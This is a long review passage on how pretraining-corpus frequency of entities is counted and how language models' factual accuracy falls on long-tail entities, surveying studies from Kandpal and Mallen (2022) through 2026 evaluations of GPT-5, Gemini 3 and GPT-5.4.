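# Pretraining Frequency, Embedding Distance and Long-Tail Factual Accuracy in Language Models

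## What is long-tail knowledge, and how is an entity's frequency counted?

Long-tail knowledge consists of the many facts that each appear only rarely in a language model's training text, such as the birthplace of a minor poet or the director of a forgotten film. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text and writes an answer one word at a time. Models answer questions about famous people and places more accurately than questions about obscure ones. To find out how much of that difference comes from the training text, researchers have to count how often the text mentions each entity, such as a person or place. For a modern model, this means searching a vast number of documents in which an entity may appear under several names or share its name with others.

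### Basic concepts

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of building a language model. A training program splits a very large collection of text, the *pretraining corpus*, into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It feeds these to the model in batches, and after each batch it adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *parameters*, so that the tokens that actually came next become slightly more probable. The corpus does not label which sentences are facts. A pretrained model completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence" because training on passages about Dante made that completion probable.

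Researchers usually write facts as *triples* of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The subject and object are *entities*, which are people, places, works, organisations and other distinct things, whatever name a text uses for them. Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores a very large number of triples, and a program can use a template to turn each one into a question.

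Researchers use *closed-book question answering* to test whether a model can produce the object of a triple. The model receives the question but no documents, so a correct answer has to come from its parameters. The prompt usually starts with a few solved examples that show the expected format. A program marks the output as correct if it matches or contains an accepted answer.

This research often uses two counts. *Entity frequency* is the number of times an entity appears in the pretraining corpus, or the number of documents that contain it. The *co-occurrence count* is the number of documents or passages that contain both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence.

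Some entities are mentioned far more often in a corpus than others. Zipf's law, which linguists first noticed in word counts, holds that the *r*th most frequent item occurs about *C*/*r* times, where *C* is the count of the most frequent item. In an invented corpus with a million entities, where the most frequent has a million mentions, the tenth has 100,000, the thousandth 1,000 and the hundred-thousandth 10. The top thousand entities, or 0.1% of the list, account for 52% of all mentions. The long tail is the 900,000 entities below rank 100,000, which have fewer than ten mentions each and together account for 16%. An entity picked at random from the list is in the tail nine times out of ten, but a mention picked at random from the text refers to a tail entity only about one time in six. A test that samples entities from a database is therefore much harder for a model than one that samples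 the questions people commonly ask.

Entity counts in real corpora have the same shape, even among well-known entities. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports how often 215 countries and territories appear in the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2-13B, a model whose training data is public. The counts follow a Zipfian curve, with a few names, including the United States and France, appearing far more often than the great majority.

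Studies use different conventions to decide how rare an entity must be to belong to the long tail. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that the literature has no single agreed definition. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient, and they sort rare knowledge into linguistic, cultural, domain-specific and temporal kinds. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark for turning triples about rare entities into sentences, uses the 80/20 rule. It ranks the entities in a category, such as artists, by their number of Wikidata statements. The top fifth of entities hold four-fifths of the statements, and the remaining entities make up the tail. Other studies set the cutoff at a fixed number of documents or name occurrences. An entity can therefore be in the tail in one study but not in another, even when both use the same corpus.

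An *embedding* is the vector of numbers a model uses to represent a token or a text. The model looks up a starting vector for each token of a question and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens. The vectors inside the stack, called hidden states, are also embeddings in the broad sense. Texts with similar wording or subject matter tend to have embeddings that are close together. The *embedding distance* from a new question to a reference set of familiar ones can therefore measure how unusual the question is.

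A measure of this kind gives each question a risk score, and researchers usually evaluate the scores using *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with risk scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones, with scores 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, only 0.4 and 0.5 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, researchers can use it to compare a frequency count with a distance even though the two have different units.

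### Linking names to entities

The most direct way to count entities is to identify what each name in the corpus refers to. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* with an *entity linker*, a program that finds names in a text and matches each to a database entry. Given the opening of a short biography of Dante, their linker (DBpedia Spotlight) returns the entries for Dante Alighieri, Florence and Italy. They ran the linker on every document and listed the documents in which each entity occurs.

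Suppose that in a tiny invented corpus, Dante occurs in documents 4, 17, 52 and 90, and Florence in documents 17, 33 and 52. Their entity frequencies are four and three. The question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" has three accepted answers: Florence, City of Florence and Italy. The linker processes the question together with all its accepted answers because the extra context makes the matches more accurate. The pipeline keeps the most common entity from the answers, Florence, and then the entity from the question that shares the most documents with Florence, which is Dante. Both entities occur in documents 17 and 52, so their co-occurrence count is two. Kandpal and colleagues call such documents the relevant documents for the question.

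A document must mention both entities to be counted, because a page about Dante's exile, for example, raises Dante's frequency without giving his birthplace. Kandpal and colleagues relied on a finding by Elsahar and colleagues that a text mentioning both the subject and the object of a triple often also contains the relation. They also compared the pair count with separate counts of the question entity and the answer entity. For questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents, neither separate count was related to accuracy.

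They ran the linker over five corpora: the Pile (825 GB from 22 mostly English sources), the English part of ROOTS (490 GB), C4 (305 GB of filtered web pages), OpenWebText (39 GB of pages that Reddit users linked to) and a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Processing the 2.1 TB of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The questions came from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

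Some documents that mention both entities do not contain the fact. To estimate how many, Kandpal and colleagues read one randomly chosen relevant document for each of 300 question-answer pairs from TriviaQA. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, 27% contained something pertinent but not enough, and 40% were of no use. The sampling error on the first figure is about five percentage points either way. One of their questions asks which New York building designed by William Van Alen was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A page that credits him with the Chrysler Building but doesn't mention brick would fall into the 27%.

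If a reader could learn the answer from only about a third of the documents counted, a co-occurrence count of 1,000 represents some 330 useful documents. This would do little harm if the share were the same for common and rare pairs, because Kandpal and colleagues sort their questions into bins a factor of ten wide, and dividing every count by three would move all the questions down by about half a bin. But the share may vary. Dante and Florence appear together in pages on tourism, opera and banking history as well as in biographies, while a minor poet and his home village may appear together only on the page that gives his birthplace. If so, the raw counts exaggerate the difference in real support between famous and obscure facts. On the other hand, a single mistaken link distorts a count of three far more than a count of three thousand. One average over 300 pairs cannot show whether or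 how the share varies with frequency. It also measures only precision, since documents that the pipeline missed were never in the sample.

Kandpal and colleagues drop a question when the linker finds no entity in the question or its answer. They also drop every question with a co-occurrence count of zero, reasoning that a zero probably reflects a linking error. That is surely true of many zeros, but a fact that the corpus never states would also have a count of zero, so their data omit the far end of the tail.

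One way to exclude documents that mention both entities without the fact is to count only mentions that are close together. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact only when both entities appear in the same sentence. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a window of 1,000 tokens in *QuCo-RAG*, a system that decides when a model should look up documents. A narrow window excludes the tourist pages, but it also excludes a biography that names Dante in one sentence and continues "He was born in Florence" in the next. No window size avoids both errors. Min and colleagues sensibly conclude that there is strong reason to doubt a claim relating two entities that never appear together in a corpus, but that appearing together is little evidence of any particular relation.

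### Searching for exact strings

Three weeks is a long time to spend on counting, and the corpora have grown since. String search counts exact sequences of tokens without identifying what they refer to. A run of *n* consecutive tokens is an *n-gram*. The older method stored the counts of all n-grams in a table, whose size grows almost exponentially with *n*. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of the five-token table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens at 28 TB.

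Their own engine stores no counts. It relies on a *suffix array*, which is easiest to follow on their toy example, the string "aabaca". A suffix is whatever remains of the string from some position to the end. The string has six suffixes, and in alphabetical order they are:

| Row | Starts at letter | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
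| 6 | 5 | ca |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. It works as an index because every occurrence of a search string begins some suffix, and alphabetical order puts all suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To count the letter "a", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with "a". These are rows 1 and 4, so the count is four. For "ab", the first and last rows are both row 3, so the count is one. To find each of these rows, the program compares the search string with the middle row, discards the half that cannot contain the row it needs, and repeats, instead of scanning every row. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, finding each row takes about forty halvings. The starting positions listed from the first row to the last also show where each occurrence is in the corpus.

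The real index uses tokens instead of letters and takes 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for the pointer. Liu and colleagues built it for the 1.4 trillion tokens of the open RedPajama corpus in about two days on one machine with 128 processors. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and the time hardly depends on the length of the string, which they tested up to 1,000 tokens. The engine also accepts searches with AND and OR, so a researcher can search for documents that contain both "Dante" and "Florence" and get a rough co-occurrence count without a linker. An index of the OLMo 2 corpus, which has about 4 trillion tokens, takes up about 28 TB of disk according to Min and colleagues, but needs no graphics processors and very little memory.

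An exact search misses text that states the same fact in different words. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, searched RedPajama for the n-grams of test questions. They found that 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token sequences in one collection, NQ-Open, occur nowhere in 1.3 trillion tokens, including plain phrases such as "asked king to send him". The corpus may still contain the answer in other words. Token boundaries also add some noise. The tokenizer in this study splits "Manifesto" into "Man", "if" and "esto", so one word counts as a three-token sequence. Searching for names therefore makes more sense than searching for whole statements. Min and colleagues count the two entities of a triple and leave out the relation, because names vary less than relations, which one text may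 express as "employed by" and another as "worked at".

Counting an entity's mentions by searching for its name can produce errors in either direction. A search for "New York City" undercounts the city because it misses texts that use only "NYC". Shared names can cause an overcount, since "Buffalo" may refer to a city, a football team or an animal. Overcounting deserves more attention in work on the tail, because an unknown person with a common name may appear famous when the count includes mentions of everyone else with that name.

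Adding aliases to the search finds more mentions of an entity but also returns more false matches. For example, Wikidata's aliases for Buffalo include "City of Light", which most writers use for Paris. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *LMEnt*, using a copy of Wikipedia in which they had annotated the entities. When they searched for an entity's official name alone, the share of returned passages that concerned the entity fell as low as 84%. When they added aliases and ignored capitalization, it fell to 27%. Searching by annotated entity kept it at 97% or higher.

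Even with a complete list of an entity's aliases, researchers must decide whether to count each name separately or add the counts together. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* adds "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." into one total, which is reasonable if a model stores what it learns by entity rather than by name. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking about the same fact under different names. When asked for David Guetta's occupation, Pythia-12B, an open model, output DJ, but for his pseudonym, Jack Back, it output actor. It also got the sport of the footballer José García Castro wrong under that name, his Wikipedia title, but right under his nickname, Pepillo II. In a preliminary trial, the model's answers disagreed for 23.7% of such pairs of names. Across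 the models whose corpora they could search, higher accuracy was associated with both the frequency of the particular name and the total for the entity, and the total often added information that the name's frequency did not provide. A good count would therefore include both numbers, but most studies have only one.

### Stand-ins from outside the corpus

Both methods require the training corpus, which the developers of most leading models do not publish. Researchers without access to it use *popularity*, a substitute for entity frequency taken from another source. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly page views of an entity's Wikipedia article. Their practical reasons were that linking entities across billions of tokens takes enormous computation or yields noisy estimates, and that the corpus of GPT-3, one of the models they tested, was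 closed. They also objected in principle to co-occurrence counts, which require knowing the correct answer. To count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, a system must already know that Florence is the answer. It can look up the page views of Dante's article from the question alone, so it can use them to judge its chances of being right before it answers.

EntityQuestions, an older test set that Mallen and colleagues also used, measures an entity's frequency by the number of Wikipedia hyperlinks that point to it. Under Wikipedia's style guide, editors should link only the first mention in an article, so this number is closer to a count of documents than of mentions. *TailNLG* uses Wikidata statements to measure how much contributors have recorded about an entity.

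All of these measures are easy to obtain, but none of them shows how often an entity appears in the training text. Page views reflect what readers look up, which changes with the news. An actor who becomes famous this year has high page views but may be almost absent from a corpus that closed two years ago. A beetle species or a small village may have an article that hardly anybody opens and still appear in many lists, gazetteers and databases across the web. Also, no property of the subject alone can separate a well-documented fact about an entity from a poorly documented one, so Dante's birthplace and his grandmother's name get the same popularity score. Consistent with these limitations, Gottesman and colleagues found that co-occurrence in the corpus tracked the accuracy of their one-billion-parameter model more closely than page views did.

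The other kind of stand-in is a count from another model's open corpus. Kandpal and colleagues estimated counts for GPT-3 by scaling up OpenWebText counts to the size of GPT-3's training set, and they put the results in an appendix because the estimates were uncertain. Min and colleagues used counts from the OLMo 2 corpus for Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, arguing that all large corpora draw on the same web crawls, books and encyclopedias.

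The best direct evidence for this practice comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who compared the co-occurrence counts of TriviaQA questions across their five corpora. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two corpora match when the questions are ranked by count, with 1 for identical rankings. The ten pairs of corpora gave values from 0.87 to 0.97. All the values below 0.94 involve Wikipedia, the source of most popularity scores, so the four web-based corpora agree with each other better than any of them agrees with Wikipedia.

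These figures are high enough to infer that if one question has much more support than another in the Pile, it very probably has more in C4 too. Researchers can therefore use an open corpus to estimate how a question ranks by rarity in another English web corpus.

A rank correlation between two corpora does not justify using one corpus's counts for the other, because it ignores scale. The Pile is about 20 times the size of OpenWebText, so a fact with 200 relevant documents in the Pile may have ten in OpenWebText without any change of rank. A threshold such as "fewer than 100 documents" therefore has to be set separately for each corpus. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee agreement within the tail. TriviaQA questions are mostly about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, and over so wide a range two rankings can agree almost perfectly even if they order the questions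 with two, five or nine documents very differently.

The values are probably higher for two reasons. The same linker processed all five corpora, so it will tend to misread the same names in each. The corpora also overlap. The Pile contains a copy of Wikipedia, a successor to OpenWebText and pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive from which C4 derives. This overlap isn't a problem for studying what models have in common, since closed corpora presumably share it. But none of the five belongs to a closed model, and Mallen and colleagues left open whether public corpora reflect private ones.

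Min and colleagues offer indirect support, since their system improved the answers of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with counts from the OLMo 2 corpus. But the system needs only rough counts. Its two checks are whether a pair of entities ever appears together and whether the names in a question are rare on average. With OLMo 2 itself, the results barely changed when they raised the cutoff for "rare" from a thousand occurrences to ten million. Counts from another model's corpus can therefore be good enough for this system but still too coarse to show how accuracy changes between five documents and fifty.

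## How much does accuracy rise with frequency?

In 2022, two research groups independently measured how accuracy varies with frequency. Kandpal and colleagues compared accuracy with co-occurrence counts from the training corpus, while *When Not to Trust Language Models* compared it with Wikipedia page views. The models they tested are now several generations old, but later studies have mostly repeated one of these two designs.

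### Accuracy against co-occurrence counts

Kandpal and colleagues needed models whose training text was public, so they used two families. The research group EleutherAI trained the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, on the Pile. The BigScience collaboration trained the BLOOM models, which range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, on ROOTS. Each prompt contained four solved examples and then a question from TriviaQA or Natural Questions. The model produced its most probable token at each step, and its answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

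They then binned the questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and averaged the accuracy within each bin. They left out bins with fewer than 500 questions, so random sampling error should move any point on their curves by no more than about four percentage points.

The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions correctly at about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% at about 10,000. Those two counts are three tenfold steps apart, so accuracy rose by an average of at least 10 points per step. For a count *n* between 10 and 10,000, a rough formula is

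accuracy (%) ≈ 25 + 10 × (log₁₀ *n* − 1).

Doubling the number of documents adds about 3 points, and multiplying it by five adds about 7. Raising accuracy by 10 points takes 90 more documents when starting from 10, but 9,000 more when starting from 1,000. This is why Kandpal and colleagues expected a corpus five times as large to bring little benefit for rare facts. The formula only summarises the measured range, but if the trend continued beyond it, the model would need about 100 million relevant documents to reach 95% accuracy.

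The GPT-Neo models gave curves of the same shape, as did Natural Questions, though BLOOM's accuracy was lower on that collection.

Accuracy also rises with the number of documents that mention the question's entity, and with the number that mention the answer's entity. Either count might affect accuracy directly, or it might rise with accuracy only because famous entities share more documents with other entities. The previous section's comparison of questions whose two entities share fewer than five documents separates these explanations. Some of these questions are about famous people and some about obscure ones, but the corpus contains little about any of the facts they ask for. If general exposure to Dante helped a model with every fact about him, models should still have answered the questions about famous people more accurately, but they did not.

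Suppose a corpus has 50,000 documents that mention Dante, of which 9,000 also mention Florence and 40 also mention his wife, Gemma Donati. By the formula above, BLOOM-176B should correctly answer about 55% of questions with 9,000 relevant documents and 31% of questions with 40. Dante's entity frequency is 50,000 in both cases. Entity frequency predicts accuracy across many questions because frequent entities have more well-documented facts on average, but it is a weaker predictor than the frequency of the fact itself.

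The control is convincing only for poorly documented facts. With just one to four shared documents, a model gets few questions right, which leaves any predictor little variation to explain. General exposure to an entity may still help with facts that have hundreds of shared documents.

### PopQA and the correlation with page views

Questions about famous subjects dominate Natural Questions and similar collections, so Mallen and colleagues built their own test set, PopQA. It has about 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples with 16 relations, including occupation, place of birth, director, author, mother, religion, sport and country. They wrote one template for each relation, such as "Who was the director of ...?", and inserted the subject's name. Any object that Wikidata lists for the subject and relation counts as a correct answer.

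Triples drawn evenly from Wikidata would nearly all have had obscure subjects. Mallen and colleagues therefore gave common names an advantage. For each triple they drew a random number *R* between 0 and 1 and kept the triple only if

*f* > e^(8*R* − 6),

where *f* is the frequency of the subject's names in an 800 MB sample of C4. The right-hand side ranges from 0.0025 to 7.4. A subject with *f* = 1 therefore passes three times out of four, and any subject with *f* above 7.4 always passes. A subject with *f* = 0 never passes. Since the sample is less than 0.3% of C4, the rule as written shuts out many entities that the full corpus does mention a few times. PopQA extends much further into the tail than Natural Questions, but it does not include the far end.

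They tested ten models: four sizes of OPT, an open family from Meta, four sizes of GPT-Neo, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The open models received 15 solved examples and GPT-3 received none, which saved money. An answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer, a more lenient rule than the exact match that Kandpal and colleagues required. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and the largest GPT-Neo model answered 25% correctly.

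For each model, Mallen and colleagues calculated the correlation between the logarithm of the subject's page views and whether the answer was correct (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The correlation was about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 0.4 for davinci-003, the later of the two GPT-3 versions. Larger models generally had stronger correlations. A model that gets few questions right even about popular subjects can show only a small rise in accuracy with popularity.

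A correlation of 0.4 means that popularity accounts for 0.4², or 16%, of the variance in correctness. If a model is right 35% of the time, and log popularity follows a bell curve of the same width among its right and wrong answers, this correlation implies that the model is right on about 65% of the questions in the most popular fifth and 11% of those in the least popular fifth. A plot of average accuracy by popularity would therefore show a steep rise.

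Popularity is much less useful for predicting the result of a single question. Always predicting that this model will be wrong is correct 65% of the time, and the best possible predictions from subject popularity are correct about 71% of the time. The AUROC is about 0.74, so when a question the model answered correctly is paired with one it answered incorrectly, the correctly answered question has the less popular subject about a quarter of the time.

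If BLOOM-176B's questions were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 10,000 relevant documents, a 10-point rise in accuracy per tenfold increase in documents would correspond to a correlation of just under 0.2 on single questions. Averaging hundreds of questions per bin removes nearly all the variation unrelated to frequency, including differences in how hard the wording is and how easily a model can guess the answer.

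Some of the looseness comes from using page views. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.34 between a year of page views and the number of times each entity's name appeared in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles. If page views predicted accuracy only as a stand-in for this count, their correlation with accuracy could not exceed 0.34, yet it was about 0.4 for GPT-3. The comparison is imperfect because the two correlations cover different entities and 200,000 articles are a small sample of a model's training text. Page views may correlate better with name counts in the full corpus. They may also reflect something a name count misses, such as how much of the writing about an entity covers the facts people ask about.

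### Relations with guessable answers

The link between popularity and accuracy also depends on the relation. In the models Mallen and colleagues tested, accuracy rises steadily with page views for "director", but for "country" it is high throughout and shows no trend in any model.

A model can often guess what country a place is in from its name alone. A village with a Polish-sounding name is probably in Poland, even if the corpus rarely mentions it. This sometimes fails. When Mallen and colleagues asked davinci-003 what country Pierre is in, it answered France, but the question was about the capital of South Dakota. When a relation has few possible answers, such as colour, a model can also guess a common one, and models often output red, the most common answer.

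Guessing makes accuracy rise less steeply with frequency because it helps most where the model knows least. If a model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest correctly at a rate *g*, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. Suppose it knows 10% of the facts about obscure subjects and 60% of those about famous ones. For a relation such as "director", where a guess almost never succeeds, accuracy rises from about 10% to about 60%. For a relation where 70% of guesses succeed, accuracy rises only from 73% to 88%, even though the model knows the same share of facts.

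A rise of 15 points would still be visible, so the flat line for "country" suggests that obscure subjects may also be easier to guess. Mallen and colleagues found a clear case of this in EntityQuestions, the older test set. Many of its questions about capitals concern little-known places whose names contain the answer, such as the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, whose capital is Marseille. For this relation, accuracy was high for the least and most popular subjects and lower in between, so for some models it correlated negatively with popularity. In PopQA, the correlation for the same relation was positive and fairly strong.

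The mix of relations can therefore change the apparent effect of frequency. Gottesman and colleagues tested their Wikipedia-trained models on PopQA and reported 7.4% accuracy overall but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the corpus. OLMo-2-1B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, reached 13.9% and 74%. The number of passages that mention both entities predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one alone, including for models trained on broader corpora, which agrees with the control of Kandpal and colleagues. But guessing may explain part of the ninefold difference in the Wikipedia-trained models, since countries often appear alongside their towns and "country" questions are easy to guess. A fair comparison would need the same mix of relations at every frequency.

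### Replications with other questions and languages

*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses such a balanced design. Its 18,171 questions cover films, books, academic research and a broad selection from DBpedia, a database that volunteers extract from Wikipedia. It ranks the entities of each type by popularity, using votes or views where available and otherwise the number of recorded facts or works. The *head* is the top entities that together account for a third of the total popularity, the *torso* is those that account for the next third, and the *tail* is the rest. Every question template is used equally often for the three groups, so a different mix of relations cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

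These groups are extremely unequal in size. In the invented corpus of the previous section, which has a million entities whose counts follow Zipf's law, the head would contain 68 entities, the torso about 8,200 and the tail the other 992,000. In the real film data, 767 titles were in the head, 4,113 in the torso and 7.5 million in the tail.

The prompt told the models to answer "unsure" when they lacked confidence. ChatGPT graded the answers, and its grades agreed with human judgement on 98% of a sample of 840. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

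| Model and group | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or blank | Correct when it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 63% |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% | 63% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% | 29% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 14% |

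Accuracy fell by half or more from head to tail entities for both GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 answered "unsure" much more often for tail entities, but the answers it did give were right almost as often as for head entities. Llama 2 declined to answer at nearly the same rate for all three groups and gave more wrong answers in the tail. A curve showing only the percentage correct would hide this difference, which matters to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

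The decline also varied by subject. GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of the questions about head films, 55% of those about torso films and 11% of those about tail films. For books, its accuracy was 23% in the head, 24% in the torso and 17% in the tail. Popularity within a field does not make up for the field's obscurity, since GPT-4 correctly answered only 16% of the head questions in the academic domain.

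Sun and colleagues also tested whether a relation's frequency mattered. On the broad DBpedia questions, GPT-4 scored 43% for common relations and 37% for rare ones, while ChatGPT did slightly better on rare relations (22%) than on common ones (19%). Both differences are much smaller than GPT-4's 20-point gap between head and tail entities on the same questions. How often a relation appears in a database seems to matter much less than how easily a model can guess the answer.

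The popularity of the answer may also affect accuracy. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of the correct author, Stuart Woods. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found the same tendency to choose popular entities in multiple-choice tests of 22 models. On one set of questions, the models' accuracy fell sharply when they chose a very popular entity, although they were about equally confident whatever they chose. Models are more likely to answer correctly when the subject is popular, but they may give a popular answer simply by default. The correlations that Mallen and colleagues calculated for PopQA use only the subject's popularity, so they cannot show this effect.

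The basic trend also appears outside English. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) sorted Bengali cultural terms into five groups by popularity and found that six models were more accurate on the more popular terms. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) counted facts in 12 languages in Dolma, a mostly English open corpus, and compared the counts with a model's answers at ten points in its training. In every language, the model was more likely to answer correctly about frequent facts. This relation appeared after about 30,000 training steps and kept strengthening.

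The multilingual results also show that a low count can be misleading. In many of the languages, the model correctly answered a substantial number of questions about facts that the corpus rarely states in that language, mainly because of transfer between languages. For example, a model may learn a person's birthplace from English pages and then give it in another language. A count limited to the language of the question would put such a fact in the tail, even though the corpus as a whole documents it well.

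### Measurements on GPT-5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4

Newer models still answer questions about popular entities more accurately than questions about less popular ones. Researchers from Google and the Technion tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it correctly answered four questions about it, two asking for the object and two asking for the subject. The model had eight attempts at each question, and more than half of its gradable answers had to be correct.

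They also tested whether the model had stored each fact by giving it the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact and asking it to supply the missing entity. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Of these stored facts, it could recall 84.6% and 63.3%, respectively, without first writing out any reasoning. Multiplying the two rates shows that it could recall about 84% of all the facts from the most viewed pages this way, and about 60% from the least viewed. This 24-point difference is large, especially since even the subjects in the least viewed fifth have Wikipedia articles.

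Instead of asking short questions, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had GPT-5 and two much smaller open models write a text on each of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They divided these entities into head, torso and tail by English page views, using the same rule of thirds as Sun and colleagues. A language model then split each text into single claims and checked whether passages from Wikipedia supported them. The table gives the share of GPT-5's claims judged to be supported, first with only the entity's own article as evidence and then with Wikipedia search results added.

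| Subject and evidence | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, own article | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Rivers, with search results | 66% | 60% | 53% |
| Disasters, own article | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Disasters, with search results | 76% | 72% | 62% |
| Cars, own article | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Cars, with search results | 67% | 64% | 59% |

GPT-5's claims passed less often for rarer entities in every row, but the size of the drop depends heavily on what evidence the checker had. Adding search results shrinks the difference between head and tail from 24 points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters and from 14 to 8 for cars. One reason is that the article on a minor river is short and leaves many true claims unconfirmed, which exaggerates the model's errors in the tail. But scores for famous entities also fell when the checker had more material, even though the claims were the same.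 The checker used only the five highest-ranked paragraphs for each claim, so the search results may have pushed out better ones. The size of the true gap is therefore uncertain, though accuracy is clearly lower for rarer entities.

Braslavski and colleagues also ran a simpler test without this checker, comparing the river lengths in the generated texts with those in Wikidata. GPT-5's root-mean-square error was 51 km for head rivers, 67 km for torso rivers and 99 km for tail rivers, even though popular rivers are generally longer, which leaves more room for large errors. Wikidata also contains mistakes, such as a length of 1.6 miles for the Chicago River, which Wikipedia gave as 156 miles.

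In Chinese, the trend for GPT-5 was weaker. The share of supported claims about disasters was 45% in the head, 47% in the torso and 39% in the tail. The checker is less reliable in Chinese, and the popularity measure is probably also part of the reason. English and Chinese page views for the same disasters correlate at only 0.16, so an event that English readers often look up may be obscure in Chinese, and vice versa. For rivers, where the correlation is 0.62, GPT-5's score fell from 50% in the head to 35% in the tail.

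*Beyond Questions* (2026) reports results that seem at first to contradict these. It tested three models on 600 entities, ranked by popularity (their number of Wikidata statements). It measured both *precision*, the share of a model's claims that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the reference facts that the model produces. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 34% to 47%, but its precision fell from 69% to 62%. Popularity hardly affected the results for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which had a recall of about 9% in every group.

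A difference in how much the models wrote could explain why GPT-5's precision rose with popularity in one study and GPT-5.4's fell in the other. GPT-5's texts contained nearly as many claims about tail rivers as about head rivers (27 on average against 30), so the texts about tail rivers included more claims that were likely to be wrong. GPT-5.4 appears to have made more claims about popular entities than about obscure ones, which would raise its recall for the popular group but also add errors. If this explanation is right, both models have learned more about popular entities, and this raises precision when the amount of text is nearly fixed and recall when the amount can vary.

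## Do larger and newer models close the gap on rare entities?

Larger models answer more questions correctly overall, but the two groups that measured the effect of frequency in 2022 disagreed about whether they also improve on rare entities. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with model size, whereas *When Not to Trust Language Models* found hardly any improvement. Later studies, some on models about ten times as large, explain much of the disagreement.

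### The disagreement of 2022

Kandpal and colleagues took the questions in Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted each BLOOM model's accuracy against the logarithm of its parameter count. The points lay close to a rising straight line, with an R² of 0.98, meaning that the line accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy. By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match human annotators or a strong system trained for the task. In their introduction, however, they put the size needed for competitive accuracy at one quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters.

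The two numbers differ by a factor of a thousand within one paper, which suggests that neither is a usable estimate. The BLOOM models span two and a half orders of magnitude in size, and reaching 10¹⁸ parameters means extrapolating almost seven more, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate greatly. Kandpal and colleagues also got different required sizes when they repeated the extrapolation with other models and questions, but all of them were far beyond anything a developer could build.

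Mallen and colleagues looked at the 4,000 questions in PopQA with the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% of them correctly, and GPT-3 davinci-003, which probably has about 175 billion, answered 19%. Accuracy clearly improved with size only for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views. They concluded that larger models mainly remember more about popular subjects.

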